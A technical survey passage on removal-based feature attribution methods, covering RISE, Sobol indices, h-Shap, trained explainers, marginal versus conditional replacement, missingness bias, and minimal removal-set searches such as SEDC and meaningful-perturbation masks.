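Two methods from 2026 use the results so far to choose each new subset. *ShaplEIG* needs fewer runs, but takes so long to choose subsets that it is only worth using when each run is slow. *ShapleyOG* reduces this extra computation by a factor of up to 1,634. On average, it was more accurate than non-adaptive methods given the same total computing time when each model run took at least a tenth of a second, provided that several thousand runs were enough.

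### Random masks on a coarse grid

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods for images in *RISE* (2018). It divides the image into a coarse grid, often 7 × 7 or 8 × 8 cells, and keeps each cell with a fixed probability. It then enlarges this small mask to the size of the image, which blurs the edges, and shifts it by a random distance. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens the removed parts, and the network runs on the result. After N masks, the score of a pixel is

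score = (1 / average visibility) × average of (network output × visibility of the pixel)

where visibility is the value of the mask at that pixel, between 0 and 1.

Covert and colleagues show that, if we ignore the blurred edges, this score is the average prediction when the pixel is kept. A pixel with no influence therefore scores the average output over all masks instead of zero, and the scores don't add up to the prediction. Only the differences between pixels are informative.

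Fel and colleagues report that the original recommendation was 8,000 runs. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000 with an 8 × 8 grid. The method works best if the relevant parts of the image are at least as large as a grid cell.

Fel and colleagues proposed Sobol indices as a more efficient alternative. These come from sensitivity analysis, which engineers and physicists use to find out which inputs cause most of the variation in a system's output. The total Sobol index of a region is

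(average variance of the output when only this region varies) / (total variance of the output)

A region that matters only in combination with others still gets a high index, because the average covers many states of the other regions. The masks can darken each region to any degree, and the method chooses masks that cover the possible combinations more evenly than random sampling would.

To estimate the indices of d regions, the method creates two lists, A and B, of N masks each. For each region, it makes another list by copying A but taking that region's values from B. Comparing the model's outputs for A and this new list shows how much the region matters. This takes N × (d + 2) runs, or 32 × 123 = 3,936 with the recommended N = 32 and an 11 × 11 grid. Scoring each of the 50,176 pixels with the same N would take about 1.6 million runs.

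Fel and colleagues used a 7 × 7 grid to compare how quickly the two methods settle down. They measured the rank correlation between each method's map and its own map after 10,000 runs:

| Runs | Sobol indices | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 7,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

This shows how stable the maps are, though a stable map can still be wrong. It also suggests that the ranking in a RISE map is still partly random when the number of runs is close to the recommended number. On a graphics processor, the Sobol index method took 6.4 seconds per image at its recommended settings and RISE took 13.2 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for a simple gradient.

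Using Sobol indices to explain a prediction means assuming that whatever makes the output vary also explains the prediction. The indices are never negative, so they can't show whether a region counts for or against a class. In a photograph with several objects, covering a competing object may cause most of the variation. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a signed version, in which each region's sign depends on how the output changes when that region alone is removed.

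### Skipping the irrelevant parts

If a large part of an image is irrelevant, there may be no need to test anything inside it. Teneggi and colleagues based their method, h-Shap, on this idea:

1. Divide the image into four quadrants.
2. Run the network on all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of visible and covered quadrants, and calculate the four exact Shapley values.
3. Discard the quadrants with a score of zero, or below a chosen threshold.
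4. Divide each remaining quadrant into four and repeat, with the rest of the image covered, until the regions reach a minimum size.

If k of the smallest regions are relevant, this takes at most 16 × k × log₄(n) runs. For one relevant pixel in a 256 × 256 image, the limit is 16 × 8 = 128 runs. A 1,024 × 1,024 image has 16 times as many pixels, but the limit rises only to 160 runs.

h-Shap gives exact Shapley values if the model's output behaves like a logical OR, where one relevant region is enough for a positive result. For example, a blood sample is infected if it contains at least one infected cell. Each of the k relevant regions then gets a score of 1/k. On 1,200 × 1,600-pixel photographs of blood samples and on two other image tasks, h-Shap was ten to a hundred times faster than other methods based on Shapley values and located the relevant objects more accurately.

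The assumption fails when the regions become smaller than the object. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels shows too little of a cell for the network to recognise, so all its scores are near zero and the map becomes uninformative. The same happens if a network needs two distant parts of an image together, because the method covers one while examining the other. An object on the border between quadrants can also cause errors, although averaging over several shifted grids would reduce them.

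### Training a network to predict the scores

The methods so far start from scratch for every input. An analyst who needs many explanations of the same model can instead train a second network, called the explainer, to predict the scores directly. FastSHAP trains the explainer with KernelSHAP's regression, which doesn't require exact Shapley values. For each training input, it runs the original model on random subsets of the features and adjusts the explainer until its scores for the kept features add up to roughly the right output. As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* describes, FastSHAP also shifts the explainer's scores to give them the correct total. ViT Shapley applies the same approach to vision transformers, with image patches as the features.

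*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a simpler method for text. It first estimates Shapley values for a set of training texts by sampling, then trains a BERT-based explainer to reproduce them. For a new text, the explainer runs once, and the original model does not have to run on altered versions. However, the explainer can also learn the errors in the estimates.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained an explainer to rank pixels. During training, they removed regions from the image, and added them to a blank one, in the order of the explainer's scores. They rewarded scores that made the output change quickly. Sorting normally prevents this kind of training because a small change in a score either leaves the order unchanged or makes it jump, so they used a smooth approximation of sorting instead. The resulting scores are meaningful mainly as a ranking,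 since the training tests ignore the size of the differences between them.

The explainer takes 0.016 seconds per image, compared with 0.86 to 13.6 seconds for three methods that alter the input for each explanation. However, each new model needs its own explainer, and training one requires representative images and access to the model's internals. For unusual images, Schinagl and colleagues suggest a few extra training steps on the image itself. Three steps raise the time to about half a second.

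### What happens when the input grows tenfold

Choosing subsets by leverage score, pairing them, choosing them adaptively or spreading masks more evenly all make each run more informative. They reduce the number of runs by a constant factor, but a larger input still needs more of them. Only a few of the methods change how fast the number grows:

| Method | Model runs if the number of units grows tenfold |
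|---|---|
| One-at-a-time removal | 10 times as many |
| Sampling each feature separately, same relative error | about 100 times as many |
| KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP, same relative error | slightly more than 10 times with weak interactions, about 100 times with strong ones |
| Sobol indices, same number of masks per region | about 10 times as many |
| RISE, more pixels but the same grid | no more, but no finer detail |
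| h-Shap, same number of relevant regions | at most about 27 more for each relevant region |
| Gradients and LRP | no more, one forward and one backward pass |
| Trained explainer | none after training |

A larger input also makes each pass through a network slower, including a pass through the explainer.

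## What to put in place of the removed part

A feature's score depends on what replaces it, as the hospital example showed. The model in that example was a known formula. A trained model is less predictable, because training does little to constrain its output on inputs unlike the training data.

Suppose a model predicts people's height from the lengths of their left foot (L) and right foot (R), all in centimetres. In the training data, half of the people have two 24 cm feet and are 165 cm tall, and the others have two 28 cm feet and are 185 cm tall. Three models fit these people perfectly:

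- Model A: 45 + 5L
- Model B: 45 + 2.5L + 2.5R
- Model C: 45 + 15L − 10R

Marginal replacement removes a tall person's right foot length by substituting a value drawn from the whole column. Half of the draws are 24 cm, which gives the person one foot 4 cm longer than the other.

| Model | Both feet 28 cm | Left 28 cm, right 24 cm | Score of left foot | Score of right foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 185 | 185 | 10 | 0 |
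| B | 185 | 175 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 185 | 225 | 30 | −20 |

The three models agree on everyone in the data, so their scores differ only because of invented people whose feet don't match. According to model C's scores, a long right foot makes a person 20 cm shorter. Conditional replacement never creates people with mismatched feet, because if the left foot is 28 cm long, the right one must be too. But removing one input at a time then gives both feet a score of zero in all three models, since the length of either foot can be inferred from the other.

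### Pregnant men and retired children

Shuffling a column in a real table can also create impossible rows. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a table with columns for sex and pregnancy. If the table contains as many men as women, shuffling the pregnancy column creates as many pregnant men as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

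Hooker and Mentch tested what this does to permutation importance, the global ranking method that shuffles one column at a time. They generated data from a formula with ten features, so they knew the correct ranking. The first five features each had a coefficient of 1, and the ninth had a coefficient of 1.2. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked them correctly. The researchers then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. Forests and networks ranked these two above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above the ninth. Linear regression still ranked all the features correctly.

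They attribute the error to extrapolation, which means predicting for inputs outside the region covered by the training data. A smaller simulation shows how this happens in a random forest. The outcome depends only on feature 1, but feature 2 is strongly correlated with it, so the data contain almost no cases with a high feature 1 and a low feature 2. Each tree divides the inputs into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each. A rectangle that covers the empty corner must also include some training cases. In some trees, both features are high in those cases, and in others both are low. The second group of trees predicts a low outcome, so lowering feature 2 while feature 1 stays high lowers the forest's prediction and makes an irrelevant feature look important. In neural networks the error arises differently. A hundred networks trained in the same setting gave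 widely varying predictions away from the data, and this variation also raises the score.

Hooker and Mentch recommend three alternatives: drawing the new values conditionally on the other features, retraining the model without the feature, or retraining it on the shuffled column. In their simulation, all three gave about the same ranking, whatever the type of model. Each requires at least one more model, either a new predictor or a model of how the features depend on each other. For a forest trained on real data to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature ranked high in the standard permutation test but quite low after retraining.

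The alternatives also change what the score means. Under them, two features get lower scores as they become more correlated, because each can substitute for the other.

### A house worth minus a million dollars

Shapley values that use marginal replacement have the same problem, and Borgonovo and colleagues show how large the errors can be. They trained a linear regression with a term for every pair of features on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 features. For one house with a market value of $8,800, the model predicted $6,000, but the property-tax feature had a Shapley value of $448,000. The model had predicted prices of around −$1 million for some of the altered inputs used to compute that value.

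The same researchers propose a way to shuffle a column without creating such rows:

1. Convert every column to a standard normal scale, so that the lowest value in the column becomes the lowest on the new scale, and so on.
2. Predict the chosen feature from all the others by regression.
3. Shuffle the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values.
4. Add the shuffled residuals to the predictions.
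5. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The other features limit how far a new value can differ from the old one, and the new value always stays within the column's original range. If the dependence between features follows a Gaussian copula, the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones. With this procedure, the permutation importance of a zoning feature fell from about 220 to 0.72. A second procedure, which uses artificial copies of the features called knockoffs, reduced it only to 54. Scores for a random forest on the same data changed much less, so the size of the error depends on the model as well as the table.

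### Why blank regions look like crossword puzzles

Marginal replacement in a table produces some realistic rows and some impossible ones, but nearly every simple replacement in a photograph produces an unrealistic image. Few photographs contain a flat grey square like those used in sliding-window tests, a black rectangle, or a single blurred patch in an otherwise sharp scene. Images altered in these ways are off-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike anything in the training data.

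*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on two networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a value at every pixel. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a token. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers could drop a patch's token and put nothing in its place. For ResNet-50, they painted the patch black. They removed more and more patches from each of 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes.

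When half of the patches were black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm with random patches blacked out as "crossword puzzle", which is a reasonable description of the pattern of squares. The vision transformer classified versions of the same photograph as "flatworm" and "sea slug".

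With only a quarter of the image black, ResNet-50's new predictions were already mostly unrelated to the original class. Blacking out the least relevant patches first also changed its predictions quickly. A removal score therefore cannot separate the effect of losing what the patch showed from the network's response to a black square. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

Other colours gave similar results, whether the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring caused less bias, but a completely blurred photograph still held enough information for the researchers to roughly tell its class. A weaker blur looks more natural but removes less. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) nevertheless considers blurring and in-painting (filling a gap with plausible content) good candidates, though it says the field has no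 agreed best method.

Dropping tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. With black patches instead, ViT-S was more biased than with dropped tokens, but still much less biased than ResNet-50.

The bias also affects attribution scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours and found that the highest-scoring patches overlapped between pairs of colours little more than random selections would. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest changed the network's predictions about as fast as removing random ones. For the vision transformer with dropped tokens, a LIME ranking computed for that model did better than a random ranking or one computed for ResNet-50.

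### Five ways to remove a word

Jain and colleagues write that words, unlike objects in images, are easy to remove from a sentence. This holds for classifiers that only count words, such as those in the studies of web pages. But current language models also use word order, and a sentence with half its words missing is unusual text.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways to remove tokens:

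- delete them and close the gap
- replace them with a mask symbol
- replace the numbers that represent them inside the model with zeros
- leave them in place but stop the model's attention from reaching them
- fill the gaps with words that a language model suggests, and average the predictions

They trained ten versions each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Then they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They removed the same tokens for every method, so a larger drop in accuracy suggested that the method produced stranger inputs.

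The mask symbol and blocked attention worked best. With BERT on film reviews, replacing tokens with zeros was up to 10.5 percentage points less accurate than using the mask symbol. With RoBERTa, deleting tokens was up to 4.7 points less accurate than blocking attention. Filling the gaps with suggested words produces the most natural text, but it was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method.

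That last result may reflect the measure more than the method. If most of a negative review is missing, a language model may fill the gaps with praise. The new text can look normal, and a classifier that labels it positive is correct, but the experiment counts this as an error. Accuracy therefore shows how strange an input is only if the replacement adds no new evidence about the sentiment.

Hase and colleagues also explain why strange inputs are a problem, even though the score does report how much this particular model's output changed when the features changed. They give the example of a classifier trained to rate single words. Replacing the word with a mask symbol always gives the same input, which was not in the training data. The classifier's output for the mask therefore depends largely on its random starting values and training settings. Every score includes that output, although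 people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

### Filling the gap with something plausible

Zintgraf and colleagues, who adapted the 2008 method to photographs, used replacements that fit their surroundings. Their full procedure is:

1. Choose a patch of 10 × 10 pixels and the patch of 14 × 14 pixels around it.
2. Draw new values for the inner patch that are consistent with the border between the two.
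3. Run the network on the altered photograph.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times and average the predicted probabilities.
5. Compute the weight of evidence from the original prediction and this average.
6. Do the same for every other position of the patch, and give each pixel the average score of all patches that contain it.

Step 2 assumes that the colour values in a small patch follow a multivariate normal distribution, which is described by an average μ for each value and a covariance Σ for each pair. If w stands for the inner patch and b for its border, the new values vary around

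μ_w + Σ_wb Σ_bb⁻¹ (x_b − μ_b)

If the border is brighter than average, the filling is also brighter, by an amount that depends on how closely the two usually vary together. The researchers used the same distribution everywhere in a photograph because the relation between neighbouring pixels hardly depends on their position.

Marginal replacement fills the removed part of a photograph with a patch copied from the same position in another photograph. In a comparison of the two methods, conditional replacement gave maps that concentrated more on the object. In a photograph of a saxophone, marginal replacement gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

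The method is slow. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph has 215² = 46,225 positions for the patch, and trying ten fillings at each position takes 462,250 model runs. On a graphics processor, analyzing one image took an average of 20 minutes with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG, three image networks of the time.

Samples from a normal distribution can continue a colour gradient but cannot form an eye. Zintgraf and colleagues expected better generative models to improve the results but require significantly more computation. Such a model would have to generate every filling in step 2, in addition to the network's own runs.

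A better generator also makes it more important to decide what the score should measure. Suppose the generator fills a hole over a dog's left eye. The rest of the face is visible, so it draws another eye, the prediction stays the same and the eye scores about zero. That score correctly measures what the eye adds to the rest of the photograph, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the network used the eye.

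### Training the model to expect gaps

Developers can train the model on altered inputs instead of making those inputs more realistic. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each text to every training batch, with the same correct answer but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. When tokens were missing, the resulting models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. On complete texts, the models were an average of 0.7 points less accurate across six datasets.

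Jain and colleagues similarly retrained both image networks with half of the patches missing. ResNet-50 then kept its original predictions with many more patches removed, and LIME's rankings for it became clearly better than random. The vision transformer behaved almost the same as before, so it hardly needed the retraining.

This approach works best for developers who plan for explanations before they train. Retraining an existing model, or training a separate one only for the explanations, produces a different model whose scores may not apply to the one in use. Training also takes time, about 20 hours on four graphics processors for ResNet-50.

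A model trained this way also learns how to treat missing parts of an input. Its best prediction is the average outcome of the training cases that match the visible part. If the left foot is 28 cm and the right one is blank, the model should learn to predict 185 cm. This matches the result of conditional replacement without the need to draw fillings.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

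Conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs, but it has a disadvantage of its own. Model A, 45 + 5L, ignores the right foot. For a person with two 28 cm feet, the average predictions are:

| Known features | Conditional replacement | Marginal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 175 | 175 |
| Left foot only | 185 | 185 |
| Right foot only | 185 | 175 |
| Both | 185 | 185 |
| **Shapley value of left foot** | **5** | **10** |
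| **Shapley value of right foot** | **5** | **0** |

Under conditional replacement, knowing the right foot reveals the left one, so the right foot raises the average prediction by 10 whenever it is added first. It therefore gets half of the credit, even though the model doesn't use it.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use an example with the same structure to argue for marginal replacement. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. A person's feet grow together, but changing the entry for one foot does not change the entry for the other. To find out what an entry does, the analyst should therefore set it to a value and take the remaining entries from a randomly chosen real case, regardless of that value. This is an intervention in the causal-inference sense, and it requires no knowledge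 of what causes what outside the computer. Because the remaining entries come from the same case, they stay consistent with each other. The sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko does not preserve this consistency, because it draws every feature separately.

The argument affected SHAP, which people were already using. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal averages, which were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the definition was wrong and that marginal averages are the correct choice, and they warn against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional averages better.

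Shapley's dummy axiom applies to the table of averages, not to the model, so it doesn't rule out credit for a feature the model never uses. Under conditional replacement, knowing the right foot changes the average even though the model doesn't use it. Sundararajan and Najmi, who had described this problem before Janzing and colleagues, therefore proposed a stricter version under which a feature that can never change the model's output must score zero.

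Frye and colleagues objected to marginal replacement because it runs the model on impossible data points, according to the summary in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). This affects Model C, whose score of −20 for the right foot comes from a prediction about a person who could not exist.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that both kinds of replacement are useful, for different purposes. They first show how the two disagree on health-survey data from 25,535 people. A linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, so marginal replacement gave it a score of zero. Conditional replacement gave it some credit and reduced the scores of the other features. Conditional replacement could therefore help in a search for discrimination,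 because it can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out.

The researchers want the scores given to a rejected loan applicant to be "true to the model". They trained a model on data from a lending website and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. But the test favours this ranking because, like marginal replacement, it changes some entries without adjusting the others. A real applicant who pays off debts may change several entries at once.

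Their other example is a search for genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. The model is only a tool for learning about biology here, so the scores should be "true to the data". The researchers used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients but simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional replacement spread the credit over the whole group, and its ranking found more of the 40 genes than marginal replacement did. Switching to an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, also improved the results with marginal replacement, so changing the model can partly substitute for changing the replacement method.

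*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third answer, which depends on why the features are correlated. If a hidden common cause affects both features, as growth does for the two feet, the causal scores equal the marginal ones. If the features influence each other, the causal scores equal the conditional ones. If only one influences the other, as age influences years of work experience, setting the age changes the expected experience, but setting the experience doesn't change the expected age. The analyst has to know these causal relations, which Janzing and colleagues wanted to avoid.

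In the most recent paper, *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) give several definitions of an irrelevant feature without choosing between marginal and conditional methods. The right foot is irrelevant by some of these definitions, because model A's output doesn't depend on it and it adds no information about height once the left foot is known. But it is relevant by another, because people with longer right feet are taller. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should not swap methods or compare their performance unless the methods use the same definition. A benchmark that ranks marginal scores against conditional ones may therefore reflect only which definition its designers had in mind.

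### Small changes to the input or the model

The choice of replacement also affects how stable the scores are. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved upper limits for how much scores can change when the input or the model changes slightly. Let L be the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. With a fixed replacement value or marginal replacement, their results give the following limit for both one-at-a-time removal and Shapley values:

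change in the scores ≤ 2√d × L × (change in the input)

where d is the number of features and both changes are Euclidean distances. The factor 2√d is about 9 for a table with 20 features and 448 for an image with 50,176 pixels, so the guarantee becomes weaker as inputs grow. Actual scores may be far more stable than the limit.

For conditional replacement, L becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible size of the output (1 for a probability) and M measures how quickly the likely values of the removed features change with the visible ones. For a probability output and two normally distributed features on a standard scale, the extra term is 0 without correlation, about 3.1 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 10 at 0.99. Conditional replacement is usually chosen because features are strongly correlated, but strong correlation also weakens its guarantee. These limits assume exact averages,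 and conditional averages are harder to estimate, which adds further error.

When the model changes instead of the input, conditional replacement has the stronger guarantee, because its scores can differ between two models only if their outputs differ on realistic inputs. Models A, B and C agree on everyone in the data, so their conditional scores are identical. With marginal replacement or a fixed value, differences on unrealistic inputs can also change the scores.

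A dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP create, so the sensitive feature gets a low score. According to Lin and colleagues, Frye and colleagues found that conditional replacement can expose a feature hidden this way. However, a high conditional score alone does not prove that the model uses the feature, because a feature the model ignores can also score high if it is correlated with features the model uses.

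## Searching for a small part whose removal changes the prediction

Some methods search for a small set of features whose removal changes the predicted class or sharply lowers the predicted probability. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant may not need a score for every entry if they know that the model would have accepted the application without two of them. Such an explanation suits long documents, because few people could read a score for every word. It is also easy to verify, because running the model once without the set shows whether the class changes.

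### Minimal explanations of documents

Martens and Provost define an explanation of a document's classification as a set of words that meets three conditions:

- Every word in the set occurs in the document.
- Removing all the words in the set changes the predicted class.
- Removing only some of them does not.

The last condition makes the set minimal, meaning it contains no superfluous words. A minimal set is not always the smallest one, because the same document may have one minimal set of two words and another of six.

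The simplest search tries every word, then every pair, and so on. A page with 89 different words has about 2.6 million sets of up to four words, so Martens and Provost designed a faster method called SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification):

1. Remove each word of the document alone and run the model. Any word that changes the class by itself is an explanation.
2. Among the sets that have not changed the class, choose the one that moved the model's score furthest towards a change.
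3. Add each remaining word of the document to this set in turn and run the model without the enlarged set. Skip sets that contain an explanation already found, since they can't be minimal.
4. Record every set that changes the class, then return to step 2 until a limit, such as 30 rounds.

On one 89-word page, SEDC found that removing "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult" changed the predicted class. If each round extends the best set from the previous round, finding four words takes at most 89 + 88 + 87 + 86 = 350 model runs. The number of runs depends on the length of the document and the number of rounds, but not on the size of the vocabulary, because words that aren't in the document already have a count of zero.

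For a linear model, the first explanation SEDC finds is always one of the smallest possible. Such a model adds up one contribution per word, so removing a word lowers the score by the same amount whichever other words are present. Removing the k words with the largest contributions lowers the score at least as much as removing any other k words, so if it does not change the class, removing any other k words won't either.

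This reasoning fails when words interact. Suppose a nonlinear model classifies pages as adult if they score above 0, and it gives one page a score of 1.0. Removing "free" lowers the score to 0.7, while removing either "photos" or "members" lowers it only to 0.9. Removing "photos" and "members" together lowers it to −0.2, because either can substitute for the other. SEDC starts with "free" and may add the other two words before trying those two without "free". Its first explanation then has three words, although two would be enough.

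Martens and Provost therefore added a step that checks whether any words in an explanation are unnecessary, but it never found any in their experiments. They also tried replacing several words with a smaller number of others. This shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, by one word each, and took up to two hours per explanation. However, they could have missed much shorter explanations, because they skipped the replacement whenever there were more than 5,000 combinations to try. By their formula, replacing three words in a 100-word document already gives 147,440 combinations.

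### Results on 25,706 web pages

Martens and Provost tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, and a vocabulary of 73,730 words. They trained a linear support-vector machine, which classified 96.2% of the test pages correctly, and a nonlinear one, which reached 93.3%. They limited explanations to 30 words:

| Model | Pages explained | Average words in the smallest explanation | Average time to the first explanation |
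|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 84% | 15.1 | 3 seconds |
| Nonlinear | 82% | 11.1 | 169 seconds |

The nonlinear model took almost three minutes because each model run was much slower, and not because the search went down more wrong paths.

With the linear model, pages wrongly classified as adult were easier to explain than those correctly classified. SEDC explained 90% of the wrong decisions, using 9 words on average, but only 76% of the correct ones, using 15. This is useful in practice, since people are more likely to ask for an explanation when a decision looks wrong. For one harmless page, removing "searches" and "airline" corrected the mistake. Some pages that people had labelled harmless had explanations containing many obviously sexual words, which revealed that the labels were wrong.

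### Turning scores into a removal set

An analyst who already has attribution scores can use them to find a removal set. *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) proposes two methods that do this, LIME-C and SHAP-C, based on LIME and SHAP. Both use 5,000 altered inputs to score the features, then remove the highest-scoring feature, then the top two, and so on until the predicted class changes.

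The researchers compared these methods with SEDC on three text datasets and ten behavioural datasets, such as records of the films people had watched or the Facebook pages they had liked. They counted a prediction as explained if a method found a set of at most 30 features within its search limits.

| Predictions explained | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models, average | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
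| Nonlinear models, average | 88.7% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Facebook data, nonlinear model | 70.3% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Flickr data, nonlinear model | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% |

SEDC did worse on the nonlinear models because sometimes no single removal changed the score. It then chose a feature at random, and after several bad choices it could reach its limit of 50 rounds. This is the "1 OR 1" problem again, which LIME and SHAP reduce by removing many features at once.

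The Flickr result probably has a different cause. The average case had only about three features to remove, so SEDC could try nearly every combination. Most of the unexplained predictions may therefore have had no set of features whose removal would change them.

SEDC's median time was below one second on every dataset, but it slowed down when it had to remove many features. On data from a dating site, with an average of 227 features per person, a quarter of its searches took about 3.5 seconds or longer when explaining the nonlinear model's predictions. LIME-C's time hardly depended on how many features it had to remove, and three quarters of its searches on the same data took less than a second.

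LIME-C and SHAP-C don't guarantee minimal sets, because they remove features in ranked order even when one of them is unnecessary. Ramon and colleagues also cite Fernandez and colleagues' finding that a removal set may omit a feature with a high SHAP score and include one with a low score.

### Masks found by gradient descent

Removing a photograph's pixels one by one would take far too long. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, instead used a mask m with values between 0 (removed) and 1 (unchanged), as in RISE. Because the values can change gradually, gradient descent can adjust them all at once.

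In what Fong and Vedaldi call the deletion game, the aim is to lower the probability of a class while removing as little as possible. The mask minimises

f(altered image) + λ₁ × Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ × Σ|∇m|³

where f is the probability of the class. The second term penalises the size of the removed area. The third penalises roughness, since ∇m measures how much the mask changes between neighbouring positions.

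Without the roughness term, gradient descent finds masks that fool the network. Neural networks can react strongly to small, unnatural patterns, and a mask can create one using less area than it would need to cover the object. In one photograph, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp marks to the sky and left the pole that the network was supposed to recognise visible. These masks reveal a weakness in the network, but they don't show which parts of an ordinary photograph it relies on.

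The roughness term penalizes scattered removals more than compact ones. Removing 16 scattered cells of the mask incurs the same size penalty as removing a 4 × 4 block, but the scattered cells have 64 borders with the rest of the image, while the block has only 16. If each border counts as 1, the roughness penalty at the published setting of λ₂ = 0.01 is 0.64 for the scattered cells and 0.16 for the block. The difference of 0.48 is almost half of the largest possible fall in a probability.

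Fong and Vedaldi took three further precautions. They used a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells and enlarged it to the size of the image. They shifted the mask randomly by a few pixels at each step so that it could not depend on exact positions. They also usually blurred the removed parts instead of painting them a single colour. Finding one mask took 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network. The backward passes require access to the model's gradients, which SEDC does not need.

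Fong and Vedaldi checked that the masks were not just exploiting another weakness by smoothing them, making them on-or-off and applying them to 5,000 images. The class probability still fell quickly, even when they replaced the removed parts with noise or a constant colour instead of blurring them.

One mask for a picture labelled "chocolate sauce" covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Covering each object by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the prediction, possibly because spoons were more common than jars in the training images with that label. The method failed on very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the penalties on the mask's size and roughness.

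They also describe a preservation game, where the goal is to find the smallest part of the input that is enough to keep the prediction. The two games can give different answers. If a network recognises a dog from either eye, one eye is enough to keep the prediction, but changing it requires covering both.

### Choosing the area first

The penalties create a new problem, because λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much area is worth a given fall in probability, and there is no natural exchange rate between the two. Different settings give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fixed the area in advance. In their main version, which is a preservation game, the procedure is:

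1. Choose an area, such as 5% of the image.
2. Find the smooth mask of that area that gives the highest score for the class when the rest of the image is blurred.
3. Repeat with larger areas, such as 10%, 20% and 40%.
4. Report the smallest area whose score reaches a chosen threshold, such as the score of the full image.

To keep the mask to the chosen area, the method sorts the mask's values and penalises any difference from a list with the number of zeros and ones that area requires. To keep the mask smooth, it builds it from overlapping soft-edged discs, so the mask can't contain isolated specks.

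If gradient descent finds the best mask for each area, no smooth mask smaller than the result preserves the score. However, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best mask. The method also takes more computation, with 1,600 steps for each area, or 9,600 for the six areas in the main experiments.

For 98.45% of the test images, the score never fell as the area grew towards the reported size. A small part can even score higher than the whole image, as about 15% of a porcupine photograph did.

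### Searching among coarse regions

Another way to avoid specks is to search among regions too large to form them. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each image into 7 × 7 patches and looked for minimal sets that preserved at least 90% of the network's original confidence. They used beam search, which works like SEDC but extends several promising sets at once. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) says that such coarse patches are used to avoid adversarial changes to the image.

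With images divided coarsely into 49 patches, beam search tried combinations of patches and found a sufficient set of at most ten for about 80% of the images. Grad-CAM, which scores regions using gradients, and I-GOS, which optimises a continuous mask, did so for only about 50%.

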